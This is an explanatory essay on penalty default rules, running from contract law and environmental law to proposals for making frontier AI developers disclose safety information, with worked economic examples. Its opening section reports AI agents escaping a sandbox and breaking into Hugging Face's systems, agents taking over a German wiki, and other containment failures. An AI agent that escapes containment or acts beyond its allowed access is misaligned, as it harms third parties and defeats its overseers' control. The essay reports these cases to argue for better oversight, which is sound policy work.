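# Fallback rules that push AI developers to reveal safety information

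## What regulators cannot see, and what a fallback rule is

A fallback rule, which lawyers call a default rule, applies to a party unless that party arranges something else in a way the law accepts. Lawmakers can deliberately make such a rule unpleasant so that companies want to escape it. If they draft the escape route well, a company must show the regulator what it knows in order to use it. Scholars of contract law named this device in 1989, though American environmental statutes had contained versions of it since the 1970s. It could suit artificial intelligence because a few companies know far more about the dangers of their products than the governments that oversee them do.

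European officials encountered that gap in the spring of 2026. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release the model to the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. In a month of tests, the model had found "thousands" of serious flaws in operating systems, browsers and other code, including one in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. About 99 percent of the flaws still needed fixing, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

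Anthropic briefed the American and British governments on the model and published a 244-page system card, which is a developer's own account of how it tested a model. European regulators could read this account but could not check it. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* found that Germany's cybersecurity office had talked with Anthropic but had no access to the model, while Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reports that Commission officials met the company on 15 April. They then spent weeks asking for access without success, a Commission spokesman said in The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. In late May they were still seeking information about what the model could do, according to Bloomberg's *EU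 Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic did not agree to give the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the model until the start of June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

The Commission may have had no legal claim to anything more. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing that a developer does before it puts a model on the market, and *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, says Anthropic could probably rely on that exemption. OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the Commission its own cybersecurity model. So each company decided what the Commission saw in those months. The Commission said it would ensure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission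 access to new model*. By September ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5. But The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* pointed out that neither side would say which configuration the agency had, and that a model with different safeguards can give different results.

### What developers learn first

Regulators most obviously lack the results of capability tests, like those for Mythos, but four other kinds of information matter about as much.

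One thing regulators cannot see is the record of failed safeguards. A safeguard is anything a developer uses to keep a model from causing harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests or a sandbox (a sealed computing environment) for running an AI agent, a model that acts by itself over many steps. In July 2026 OpenAI agents got out of their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI, a legal think tank, noted that by late August OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had all announced serious containment failures. Such announcements leave out a good deal. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for OpenAI to explain how the Hugging Face breach had happened. Other developers would need that explanation to avoid a similar breach.

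Regulators may also not learn of incidents, events in which a model causes harm or escapes its developer's control in the outside world. In September 2026 it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and run their own message board on it. OpenAI had known for weeks and had kept quiet amid the fallout from Hugging Face, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Fortune (2026) found that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki incident fits neither category cleanly, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a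 disclosure framework within weeks* observed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns against treating OpenAI's reporting to European regulators as proof that the European duty is strong.

Developers also use their models internally before the public hears of them. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, after a 24-hour review and six weeks before the announcement. Outsiders had nothing to examine during that period. The most worrying behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents involved those earlier internal versions.

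The last kind concerns the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. A developer knows who has tried to steal its weights and how well its defences held. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, has summarised what the laws make companies report. Under California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, companies must report unauthorised access to weights only if it leads to death or injury. Signatories of the EU code must report a theft within five days, even if it has not yet hurt anyone.

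Some safety information is hard for regulators to obtain by asking, because it is tacit or does not exist yet. Engineers may have a sense of where a model is fragile that they could not easily write down. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) makes this point, and adds that developers have more information than regulators and have it earlier. If nobody at the company has tested whether a model can disable its own monitoring, there is no result for a regulator to request.

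### Six terms

Much of the argument turns on a small vocabulary.

- A *mandatory rule* binds everyone within its scope, whatever they would prefer. From 2028 Illinois will require each large frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, which the law identifies by computing power and revenue) to hire an independent auditor every year.
- A *default rule* applies unless the parties arrange something else in an accepted way. If a contract for the sale of goods names no place of delivery, American commercial law ordinarily supplies the seller's place of business.
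- A *penalty default* is a default rule that its makers deliberately set at terms a party would not want, so that the party acts or speaks to avoid it. Under the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a customer who does not mention an unusually large potential loss cannot recover it from the carrier.
- An *exit* is the approved alternative to the default, together with the conditions a company must meet and the evidence it must give. A landowner can escape the US Endangered Species Act's ban on harming protected habitat by winning approval for a conservation plan.
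- *Co-regulation* means that law sets the aims and companies help write the detailed terms under public supervision. The EU's AI Act states duties for the makers of large models, and a code of practice, drafted with those companies taking part, spells out how to meet them.
- The *shadow of hierarchy* is the threat of legislation or official intervention under which companies negotiate or regulate themselves. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access, as the Center for American Progress recounts; companies that considered its "voluntary framework" in August knew what the government could do.

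A penalty default differs from the shadow of hierarchy because it is already law. A company can read its terms instead of having to guess whether the legislature will act on a threat, and how harshly. A penalty default can also give companies a reason to write honest rules under co-regulation, which describes who writes the rules but not why companies would write them honestly.

### Default terms, trigger and exit

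Every fallback rule has terms, a trigger, and an exit. Suppose a legislature wanted to know more about how AI developers use their models internally. The terms might bar frontier developers from letting an unreleased model act unsupervised on their own networks. The trigger, which starts the restriction, might be the day the model finishes training. The exit might lift the restriction for any developer once the regulator accepts as adequate its tests of the model's hacking ability and of the safeguards around it.

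A fallback rule with no exit is a mandatory rule, and one with no working trigger is only a threat. If the terms are mild, a developer can accept them and reveal nothing. The exit needs the most care because it determines what the regulator learns. If a developer could leave the default by paying a fee, it would pay and reveal nothing. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, proposes that the regulator should ideally approve an alternative only if it achieves results at least as good as compliance with the default would. In a contract, the other party looks after its own interests and asks awkward questions before agreeing. The people whom an unsafe model might harm take no part in a developer's talks with an agency, so the exit conditions have to protect their interests and make the developer answer the questions they would have asked.

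The obvious alternative is to order companies to disclose information, as most AI laws now in force do. An order works well when the legislature can describe the information in advance and outsiders can tell when it is missing. For example, anyone can notice that a company has released a model without the safety report the law requires. But the wiki incident did not match the categories in the code, and outsiders could not tell that a report was missing because they had never heard of the event.

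Silence under an order is also ambiguous, because the developer may have nothing to report, may be concealing something, or may never have looked. The regulator must establish concealment before punishing it, and a developer that runs fewer tests has less to hand over. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) quote an Australian drug company executive who thought that if his firm fudged a research result, it was the health department's job to find out. Braithwaite's research on the pharmaceutical industry also found that companies kept one kind of record to assign blame internally and another to obscure it from outsiders. This evidence is old and comes from a different industry, and AI companies publish far more about their products than drug makers did then, but the incentive it describes does not depend on the product.

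Under a fallback rule, the regulator does not have to prove what a silent developer knew. The terms apply because the regulator has not received acceptable evidence, whether the developer never ran the tests or ran them and disliked the results. In either case, the developer has a reason to produce evidence. Karkkainen therefore uses *information-forcing* in two senses. The rule can induce a company to disclose what it already knows, and it can induce the company to find out what nobody yet knows. The second sense matters most where the company is best placed to find out, as a frontier developer usually is.

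A developer that stays silent also acts legally if it keeps to the default's terms, whereas a company that defies an order breaks the law and risks a fine. The developer can operate under those terms for as long as it prefers them to disclosing information, so the regulator has some protection even when it learns nothing.

An agency that offers an exit from a fallback rule has to judge the evidence developers bring, which takes technical staff it may not have. Karkkainen reports that critics of negotiated regulation in general expect companies to bargain strategically, powerful companies to dominate, and the talks to take up too much time and money. He proposes a harsh default to discipline the bargaining, since failure to agree then hurts the company. This works only if the agency is willing to refuse poor offers. Tacit knowledge would still be hard to write down, though a developer that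 needs the agency's approval has more reason to try than one that is filling in a form.

### From contracts to pollution, and hardly yet to AI

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in 1989, in an article on incomplete contracts. They argued that some of the rules courts use to fill gaps in a contract are harsher than the parties would have chosen, and that this harshness can be useful when one side knows something the other does not. Three years later Ayres and Braithwaite applied the idea to regulation, but gave it little space. The larger proposal in their book was "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency ratifies them, and the state punishes breaches if the company fails to. They also argued that agencies "speak more softly" when companies believe they carry big sticks. Karkkainen, who credits the two with the first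 application to regulation but calls it largely undeveloped, worked out a regulatory version in 2006. He identified five examples in American environmental law. None had operated under that name, and in some of them the effect was an accident of drafting or came from a later reinterpretation. His cases are therefore better evidence that such rules can work than that legislators know how to design them.

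As of December 2026, no proposal seems to use the term "penalty default" for a rule aimed at AI developers, though several have a similar structure. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes letting developers opt in to certification by private bodies that the government authorises. A certified developer would gain a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for anyone who meets a defined standard, against lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Certification resembles the exit from a penalty default, but the default in Ball's scheme is ordinary liability law, which was not designed to make developers disclose information, and it is uncertain whether they fear it enough to do so. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) start from the same shortage of technical knowledge in government and propose a market of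 private regulators, but they focus more on who should regulate than on what should happen to a company that does not disclose.

LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* is the closest match in form. It proposes that Congress prohibit certain high-risk uses of AI by the executive branch unless the president submits a plan and Congress approves it. Like a fallback rule, this sets a default that can be lifted through disclosure, but the government must disclose the information rather than an AI developer. Among rules already in force, the EU's code of practice is somewhat similar. A developer that declines to sign must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act and, according to official guidance quoted by METR, may face more requests for information and for access to its models.

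## How an unattractive default makes a silent party speak

Ayres and Gertner built their theory of penalty defaults around *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case of 1854 about a late delivery. A miller hired a carrier to take the broken crankshaft of his mill's steam engine to a manufacturer, who would copy it. The carrier was several days late, and the miller sued for the profits he lost while the mill stood idle. The court refused to award them. It held that a party who breaks a contract owes compensation for losses that arise in the usual course of things, and for unusual losses only if these were "in the contemplation of both parties" when they made the contract. According to Johnston's *Strategic Bargaining and the Economic Theory of Contract Default Rules* (1990), the judges apparently thought that a miller would normally have had a spare shaft.

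Under traditional theory, courts should fill a gap in a contract with the term that well-informed parties would have chosen. *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (Adler, 1999) explains that this approach would have favoured the miller. The carrier is the one who can prevent a delay, so both sides would gain if the carrier bore the full cost of a delay, took suitable care and charged for it.

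In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ayres and Gertner explained why the court's answer might still be better. The miller knew that a delay would stop the mill, and the carrier did not. If the miller can recover an unusual loss only by mentioning the risk beforehand, he has a reason to mention it, and the carrier can then take more care with that shipment and charge more for it. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott had made this point in 1980 without naming it.

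Ayres and Gertner saw other uses for harsh defaults. If a court refuses to enforce a contract that leaves out the quantity, both parties have a reason to fill in the number themselves instead of leaving the work to a publicly funded judge. And when a broker who knows the law deals with a homeowner who does not, a default that favours the homeowner makes the broker raise the subject. The homeowner then learns which terms will govern the deal, though the broker reveals no private information.

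### A hundred millers

Suppose 100 millers send their shafts with competing carriers. A delay costs 80 of them $1,000 each and the other 20 $10,000 each. One shipment in five arrives late, but a carrier that spends $300 on extra care can cut the chance of delay from 20 percent to 10 percent. The carriers know all these figures but cannot tell one miller from another. Because they compete, they charge only what they expect to spend, including damages. (The ordinary cost of transport is the same for everyone and can be left out.)

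The first default caps damages at $1,000. Extra care costs a carrier $300 but would only cut its expected damages from $200 to $100, so carriers take no extra care and charge $200. An ordinary miller pays that price and is fully compensated for any loss. A high-loss miller who stays silent pays the same $200 but also has a 20 percent chance of losing another $9,000 uncompensated, which adds an expected loss of $1,800 and brings the total expected cost to $2,000.

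If the same miller speaks up and asks for full cover, the carrier has $10,000 at stake. Taking care costs $300 and now saves the carrier $1,000 in expected damages, so the carrier does it. The price is $1,300, which covers $300 for care and $1,000 for the damages the carrier still expects to pay. The miller saves $700 by speaking up, and will do so if telling the carrier costs less than that.

Now suppose the law awards full damages unless the contract limits them. The average loss is $2,800, so a carrier that cannot tell the millers apart expects to pay $560 per shipment and charges every miller that amount. Extra care would save only $280 on average, so carriers again take none. High-loss millers stay silent because they get full cover for $560, when it would cost them $1,300 if the carrier knew who they were.

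Ordinary millers now have something to gain. An ordinary miller who can show that a delay would cost only $1,000 pays $200 and saves $360. As ordinary millers leave the pool, the average loss among those who remain goes up, so the price rises and the next one to leave saves even more. If telling the carrier costs less than $360, all 80 end up doing so. The carriers then know that anyone still silent is a high-loss miller, and they take extra care with those shipments. Full damages can therefore bring out the same information as the cap, but it comes from the ordinary millers instead of the high-loss ones, and four times as many have to pay to provide it.

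The table adds up care, losses and the cost of telling for all 100 millers, starting from a position where nobody has spoken.

| Cost of telling, per miller | Damages capped at $1,000 | Full damages |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20 speak; total $43,000 | 80 speak; total $46,000 |
| $200 | 20 speak; total $46,000 | 80 speak; total $58,000 |
| $500 | 20 speak; total $52,000 | nobody speaks; total $56,000 |
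| $800 | nobody speaks; total $56,000 | nobody speaks; total $56,000 |

If speaking costs $200, full damages lead to a worse outcome than if every miller stayed silent. Each ordinary miller saves money by speaking, but most of that saving is a cost shifted to the high-loss millers. Together, the ordinary millers spend $16,000 for better care worth $14,000.

Ayres and Gertner's case for the cap gets stronger as high-loss millers get rarer. If only one miller in 100 stood to lose $10,000, the pooled price under full damages would be $218. An ordinary miller would gain only $18 by speaking and would probably not bother. Under the cap, a high-loss miller would still gain $700 by speaking.

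The cap is not always the better default. Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell showed in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract* (1991) that the best default depends on who would have to speak and what it would cost them. Suppose 30 of the 100 millers stand to lose $10,000. The average loss is now $3,700, so a carrier that owes full damages takes extra care with every shipment even if nobody speaks, and the total is $67,000. Under the cap, carriers take no extra care with silent millers, so the total is $74,000 if millers have no way to tell carriers what they stand to lose.

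Bebchuk and Shavell also found that a cap can make people speak and still be the wrong choice. If telling costs each of the 30 high-loss millers $600, all 30 speak under the cap, because each saves $700 by speaking. The total is then $71,000, which is $4,000 more than under full damages with everybody silent. Disclosure alone is therefore a poor measure of success. The rule's designer also has to ask what people will do differently once they have the information, and whether that is worth the cost of providing it.

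The example has only two kinds of miller. In a 2006 Florida State University Law Review symposium, Oren Bar-Gill calculated the best cap for buyers whose losses vary along a continuous range. When buyers can easily disclose their losses, the best cap is well above the average loss, so a harsher default is not always better. Presumably a lower cap would make many buyers with only slightly unusual losses go to the trouble of disclosing them, for little improvement in care.

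### Why a party might stay silent anyway

The arithmetic above assumes that a miller who speaks pays only for care and cover. Johnston objected that real bargaining seldom works like that. Customers normally try to get a low price by convincing the seller that the service is not worth much to them, but a miller who wants to escape the cap in *Hadley* has to reveal that it is worth a lot.

Suppose there is only one carrier, it charges everyone $500, and delivery is worth $3,000 to a high-loss miller. A silent miller pays $500, bears $1,800 of expected loss without compensation, and comes out $700 ahead. If the miller reveals the $10,000 loss, the carrier can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of full cover for just under $3,000, which would leave the miller with almost nothing. The miller therefore keeps quiet about the loss, even though revealing it is free in this version and would lead to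 better care.

Johnston added that carriers have secrets too. Extra cover is worth most to a customer who expects delays, so a carrier that wants to sell it has to admit that its deliveries are often late, which puts customers off. Bargaining is easier for both sides when the default is full damages. The customer asks for a cheaper contract with less cover, and the carrier agrees because it is so reliable that less cover will do. Johnston therefore thought that a generous default might draw out more information than a harsh one.

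Johnston also looked for the predicted behaviour in hundreds of court cases from the previous 120 years. Very few involved an injured party who claimed to have warned the other side about an unusually large loss. Johnston did not treat this as conclusive, and it is weak evidence, because a customer who gave a warning and bought cover would have had less to argue about in court. Still, anyone who thinks harsh defaults regularly make people speak would hope to find more examples.

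It is less clear how much of this holds when carriers compete. Johnston conceded that competition stops a carrier from charging the miller as much as he could pay, but argued that it does not remove every reason for silence, particularly when customers cannot judge how reliable a carrier is. By 1999 the danger to parties with little bargaining power was a recognised limit of the theory. Adler's sources for this limit include a 1992 article by Ayres and Gertner themselves.

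Adler found another reason for silence that remains even when carriers compete and disclosure is free. In the standard example, a high-loss miller loses more when a delivery is late. Adler pointed out that losses are uncertain and that some customers are more likely to suffer one. Such customers cost the carrier more even when its liability is capped. If they stay silent, the carrier can't distinguish them from safer customers, who end up subsidizing their price.

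A variation on the millers example shows how this works. Suppose 80 of them keep spare shafts and lose $1,000 in one delay out of ten and nothing in the rest. The other 20 have no spare and lose $4,000 in every delay. With damages capped at $1,000, a carrier expects to pay $20 for a miller with a spare and $200 for a miller without one, so it charges everybody the average, $56. A silent miller without a spare therefore expects to bear $656, made up of the $56 charge and $600 of uncovered loss. Full cover with extra care would cost that miller $700. The miller therefore stays silent even if speaking is free, although extra care would prevent $400 of expected loss for $300.

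The result depends on the size of the loss. If a delay cost the same miller $10,000, staying silent would cost $1,856 and full cover would cost $1,300, so the miller would speak. To know which case applies, a lawmaker must know how likely each kind of customer is to suffer each size of loss, which is close to the information the rule was meant to reveal. Adler says this evaluation could be "a heroic task".

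One possible fix is to pay every victim of a delay the same sum, whatever the actual loss. If that sum were $100, which is the average loss per delay for a miller with a spare, staying silent would cost a miller without a spare $800, and speaking would again save $100. Adler considers such a rule but warns that if the sum is large enough, people who have lost nothing have a reason to invent a claim.

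Ayres and Gertner replied to Adler, as did Bebchuk and Shavell. Both pairs accepted that customers might hide among other customers under a harsh default, but said that this was neither inevitable nor necessarily common. In *Hadley reprise*, Adler "emphatically" agreed that such a rule can work in some circumstances, perhaps a broad range, and claimed only that the range is narrower than earlier writers had thought. They therefore disagreed about how often penalty defaults work, which none of these models can settle.

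### Whether contract law has such rules, and whether it should

Two contributors to the 2006 symposium went further than Johnston or Adler. In *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, Posner (2006) denied that such rules exist. The economist Eric Maskin did not address whether they exist, but asked whether there was any theoretical rationale for having them.

*Hadley* gives Posner's denial some support. Courts have loosened the rule since 1854, as Johnston describes, and a party who breaks a contract now generally owes compensation for any loss it had "reason to foresee". A miller can often meet that test without any special announcement. The cap may also not be a penalty. If most customers would rather pay less and accept limited damages, a court that limits damages is giving them what they want, and any information that comes out is a side effect.

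Johnston, however, reports that by the late 1980s judges were openly citing the information-forcing argument for applying *Hadley*, largely through the opinions of the American judge Richard Posner. Another possible penalty default is the insurance law rule that courts read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, considers this rule an excellent example of a penalty default as a description of what courts do, but a poor one as a recommendation, because insurers mostly do not respond by writing clearer policies. They can tolerate the penalty as long as their competitors face the same one and policyholders end up paying for it.

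Ayres answered Eric Posner and Maskin together in *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. In an earlier exchange, in 2003, he had rejected the premise behind much of Posner's criticism. Posner had faulted economists for failing to predict contract law's actual rules. Ayres called this a straw man because the leading scholars had long since stopped trying to predict them. If the theory is advice to lawmakers, a shortage of examples in contract law does not refute it, though it means the advice has had little testing there.

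Maskin's question matters more to someone writing a new rule. In the example of the 100 millers, the penalty default, which caps damages, has no advantage when telling is free, because both defaults then sort the millers perfectly. It also has none when telling costs $800, because nobody tells under either default. It does better at costs in between. When telling costs less than $360, fewer millers have to pay to tell under the cap than under full damages. At $500, the high-loss millers still tell under the cap and get better care, whereas nobody tells under full damages. So there is a reason to use a penalty default in this example, but it depends on the particular numbers and costs.

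Ten years later, Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott questioned more broadly whether lawmakers can know such facts. Scott had helped to point out the information-forcing effect in 1980. Their paper *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (2016) examined the American experts who draft model commercial codes for the whole economy. Most good contract terms depend on the trade. A buyer of wheat, which spoils, should report a defect sooner than a buyer of machines. The drafters could not learn enough about every trade to write rules like that, so they wrote vague standards, such as a duty to give notice within a "reasonable" time. Businesses disliked leaving so much to a judge and contracted out of these standards.

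Schwartz and Scott conclude that a default in contract law must satisfy an "acceptability constraint": many parties have to prefer it to the alternatives. A penalty default is designed to fail this test, so that part of their argument does not apply directly. Their point about knowledge still applies, because whoever writes a penalty default needs to know roughly how much a silent party would lose under it and how much that party would lose by speaking, though not what the ideal term is. Their account of standards also suggests that if the default required only "reasonable" safety, a company could say that it already complied, carry on as before and reveal nothing.

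The two also distinguish negligence law, which applies whether or not people like it because it exists to steer their behaviour, from contract law, which mostly serves people who may write their own terms. A regulatory default is like negligence law in that a company cannot escape it by privately agreeing to something else with a customer. The lawmaker also has to know about only a handful of companies, not every trade in the economy. But those companies change quickly, and *Obsolescence* (Schwartz and Scott, 2021) describes how contract law persistently fails to retire "rules that only solve yesterday's contracting problems". A default written for today's AI models could likewise be out of date, but still in force, within a year or two.

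Some years before these two critiques, Ayres's *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012) noted that hundreds of articles had considered penalty defaults, and argued that scholars had neglected how the law should regulate the means of contracting around a default. Parties to a contract may be able to opt out with one sentence and a higher price, but for a regulated company, opting out can be the most demanding part of the scheme.

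### From the carrier to the regulator

A developer that considers leaving a regulatory default compares two costs. Silence costs it *D*, the cost of living under the default, but only if the regulator really applies the default to it, which happens with probability *q*. Leaving costs it *E*, which covers tests, paperwork, the loss of secrecy and any new duties that follow from what it reveals. A developer that cares only about average costs will disclose when

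*E* < *qD*.

The miller's choice has the same form. A court applies the cap to every silent miller who sues, so *q* is 1. For the high-loss miller in the first example, *D* is $2,000 and *E* is $1,300 plus the cost of telling. In the variation with spare shafts, *D* falls to $656 while *E* is at least $700, so the miller stays silent.

A regulator cannot assume that *q* is 1, because *q* depends on how the default takes effect. If a default would cost a developer $50 million but has only an even chance of applying, the developer will pay at most $25 million to avoid it. The regulator could restore the incentive by doubling *D*, but that would also double the burden on a developer that stays silent for innocent reasons, such as being too small to afford the tests.

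*D* can also be smaller than it looks. As Boardman found with insurers, competitors have little reason to escape a burden that falls on all of them and that their customers pay for. Letting each developer leave the default separately helps, because once one leaves and can sell what the others cannot, the others start to lose customers by staying silent. But there are few frontier developers, and if all of them held out together, none would lose customers to the rest. The default terms would then have to hurt developers even when they applied equally to all, for example by delaying revenue that no developer could recover from its customers.

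#### When one side bargains for the public

When a miller speaks, the resulting better care saves $700, and under competition the miller gets all of it. When a developer reveals a danger, most of the benefit goes to strangers who might otherwise be harmed, and the developer may get none of it. The miller already had a private reason to want more protection, and the cap left that reason in place. A developer may have no such reason, in which case the law has to supply the entire incentive to speak through *D*.

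This also changes who is likely to speak first. Under the cap in *Hadley*, the customers with the most to lose identify themselves. Few would expect a developer with a dangerous model to do the same. Adler thinks it hardly needs explaining that parties who would impose losses on others "would not freely confess this trait". A regulatory default that restricts every silent developer works more like full damages did for the millers. It treats everyone who is silent as a possible source of large losses, so the low-risk parties have a reason to come forward. Developers with good test results will usually find it easiest to get out of the default. As they leave, the regulator can infer something about those that remain, which stay restricted in the meantime.

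Silence is weaker evidence of danger when the tests needed to escape the default are expensive, because a safe developer that cannot afford them will also stay silent. Bebchuk and Shavell's analysis also suggests that the cost of making safe parties prove themselves counts against the rule. The rule is easier to justify for five or ten large developers than for thousands of small ones.

A public agency also resembles Johnston's single carrier, because a developer usually cannot take its evidence to a competing regulator for a better offer. If the developer reveals a weakness, the agency can demand more than the weakness justifies, and a developer that expects this will keep quiet. Competition among carriers protects the miller from such treatment, but a developer has to rely on exit terms that the agency publishes in advance, with a stated consequence for each kind of finding.

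An agency could also make the opposite mistake and settle for too little. Unlike a carrier, which pays for the next late delivery if it accepts a bad explanation, an official who accepts a bad safety plan does not pay for the harm and may prefer to close the case. Fixed terms help with this too, since outsiders can compare the agency's decision with what the law required. But they also reduce flexibility, which is awkward if nobody can yet describe what good evidence would look like.

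#### When nobody has the information yet

Unlike the miller in *Hadley*, who already knew that the mill would stop, a company that has never tested its product has to decide whether to look for problems. Suppose that a test costs $2 million and has a 60 percent chance of revealing a problem that would cost $30 million to fix. If the company stays silent, the default has a 90 percent chance of costing it $20 million, for an expected cost of $18 million.

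If the company may keep a bad result to itself, it has good reason to test. If the result is clean, it shows the evidence and leaves the default at no further cost. If the result is bad, it stays silent and has lost only the price of the test. The company's expected cost is $12.8 million. But the agency will see only the clean results. The company might also run several versions of the test and submit the best one, unless the conditions for leaving the default require it to register its tests beforehand or hand over all of them.

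Now suppose the law requires the company to fix any problem it knows about. Testing then has an expected cost of $20 million: $2 million for the test and a 60 percent chance of paying $30 million. That is more than the $18 million cost of staying silent, so the duty to fix known problems leads the company not to test.

The legislature could get the company to test by raising the cost of the default. If the default cost $25 million, silence would cost the company an expected $22.5 million, so it would test. The legislature could also pay part of the cost of testing, or make the test mandatory and use the default only to influence what happens afterwards. A mandatory test works if the legislature can specify it well enough that a company cannot comply by running a weak one.

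#### When disclosure brings new duties

For a developer that already knows about a problem, the consequences of filing can make up most of *E*. The paperwork might take a week, but the filing could lead to expensive safeguards, a delayed release, closer inspection in later years, or lawsuits that use it as evidence. A regulator that counts only the paperwork will underestimate *E* and won't understand why no developer files.

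The law cannot just drop these duties, because they are often the reason for wanting the information. A carrier is told that a loss would be large so that it will take more care, and a regulator is told of a dangerous capability so that it can have someone control it. But the law can separate the consequences that reduce danger from those that merely punish candour. It could keep the developer's duty to add safeguards at its own expense, but bar the use of the filing to fine the developer for having found and reported the problem.

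## Deciding whether a fallback rule suits the information wanted

Before drafting a fallback rule, a legislature should decide what information it wants. After an escape like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandbox, the developer has logs of what the agents did, which outsiders can check. It may believe that its repairs will hold, but it can hardly prove that no agent will escape again. It may never have tested whether its other models could do the same. A full account of how the agents got out could help someone repeat the escape. Safety information may therefore be something the developer has and can prove, has but cannot easily prove, has not yet produced, or cannot safely publish. A fallback rule suits some of these kinds of information much better than others.

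There may also be no need for a rule. Economists have an argument, known as unravelling, that companies will reveal what they know without being ordered to.

### Would developers speak without a rule?

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If he says that a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. He therefore does best to state the true number. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result for "games of persuasion", in which a salesman tries to influence a buyer, or a regulated firm tries to influence its regulator, by choosing what to reveal.

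Suppose four AI developers, Alder, Birch, Cedar and Oak, sell competing models. A licence for any of their models would be worth $100 to a business if the model never failed. But failures will cost the business an average of $10 with Alder's model, $20 with Birch's, $40 with Cedar's and $70 with Oak's. Buyers know that each developer has tested its model, and publishing the result is free.

If all four stay silent, buyers expect to lose the average, $35, and pay $65 for any licence. Alder can get $90 by publishing and Birch can get $80, so both publish. Cedar would get only $60 by publishing, so it prefers to stay silent. But once Alder and Birch have published, buyers expect to lose $55 with a silent developer and pay only $45, so Cedar publishes too. Buyers now know that the last silent developer is Oak and pay $30, just as they would if Oak had published.

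The argument holds only if buyers can check what a developer publishes and know that it has a result to publish. Milgrom pointed out that this is a strong assumption, because the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

Buyers also have to be suspicious enough of a seller's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were correct. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

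If buyers in the example made the same mistake and kept expecting a $35 loss from any silent developer, Cedar and Oak would both stay silent. Their customers would pay $65 for licences worth $45 on average. Repeated feedback is also hard to get with frontier AI, because a regulator may not find out for years what a silent company knew.

### When nobody knows who has tested

Even very suspicious buyers cannot make every developer disclose safety information if a silent developer may not have looked for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) built a model around this point in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*.

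Suppose each of the four developers has a twin that has the same risk but has never tested its model, and buyers cannot tell which developers have tested. Alder, Birch and Cedar still publish, but Oak now stays silent, as do the four twins. Buyers expect to lose an average of $42 with these five, so they pay $58. Oak would get only $30 by publishing, so it gains $28 a licence by hiding among the untested twins.

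An order to publish every test result would expose Oak, but it would also affect whether developers test at all. The table shows revenue per licence, before the cost of the test, for a developer that has not tested yet and thinks the four levels of risk are equally likely.

| Rule | If it stays untested | If it tests, on average | Gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing is voluntary | $58 | $72 | $14 |
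| Developers must publish any result they have | $65 | $65 | $0 |
| A fallback rule leaves every silent developer with $30 | $30 | $65 | $35 |

When publishing is voluntary, the developer can hide a bad result, so testing is worthwhile if it costs less than $14 a licence. Under the order, the developer can't hide a result, so buyers can assume that a silent developer has none, and they judge silent developers less harshly. The developer then gains nothing by testing. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm still has some reason to test under an order, because knowing the risk helps it set its price, but it has less reason than when it may stay silent. They conclude that either regime can be better for society.

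A fallback rule legally imposes the suspicion that buyers in Milgrom's model develop on their own. The drawback is that it treats every untested developer as if buyers would lose $70, when they would lose $35 on average.

### Laws that reward ignorance

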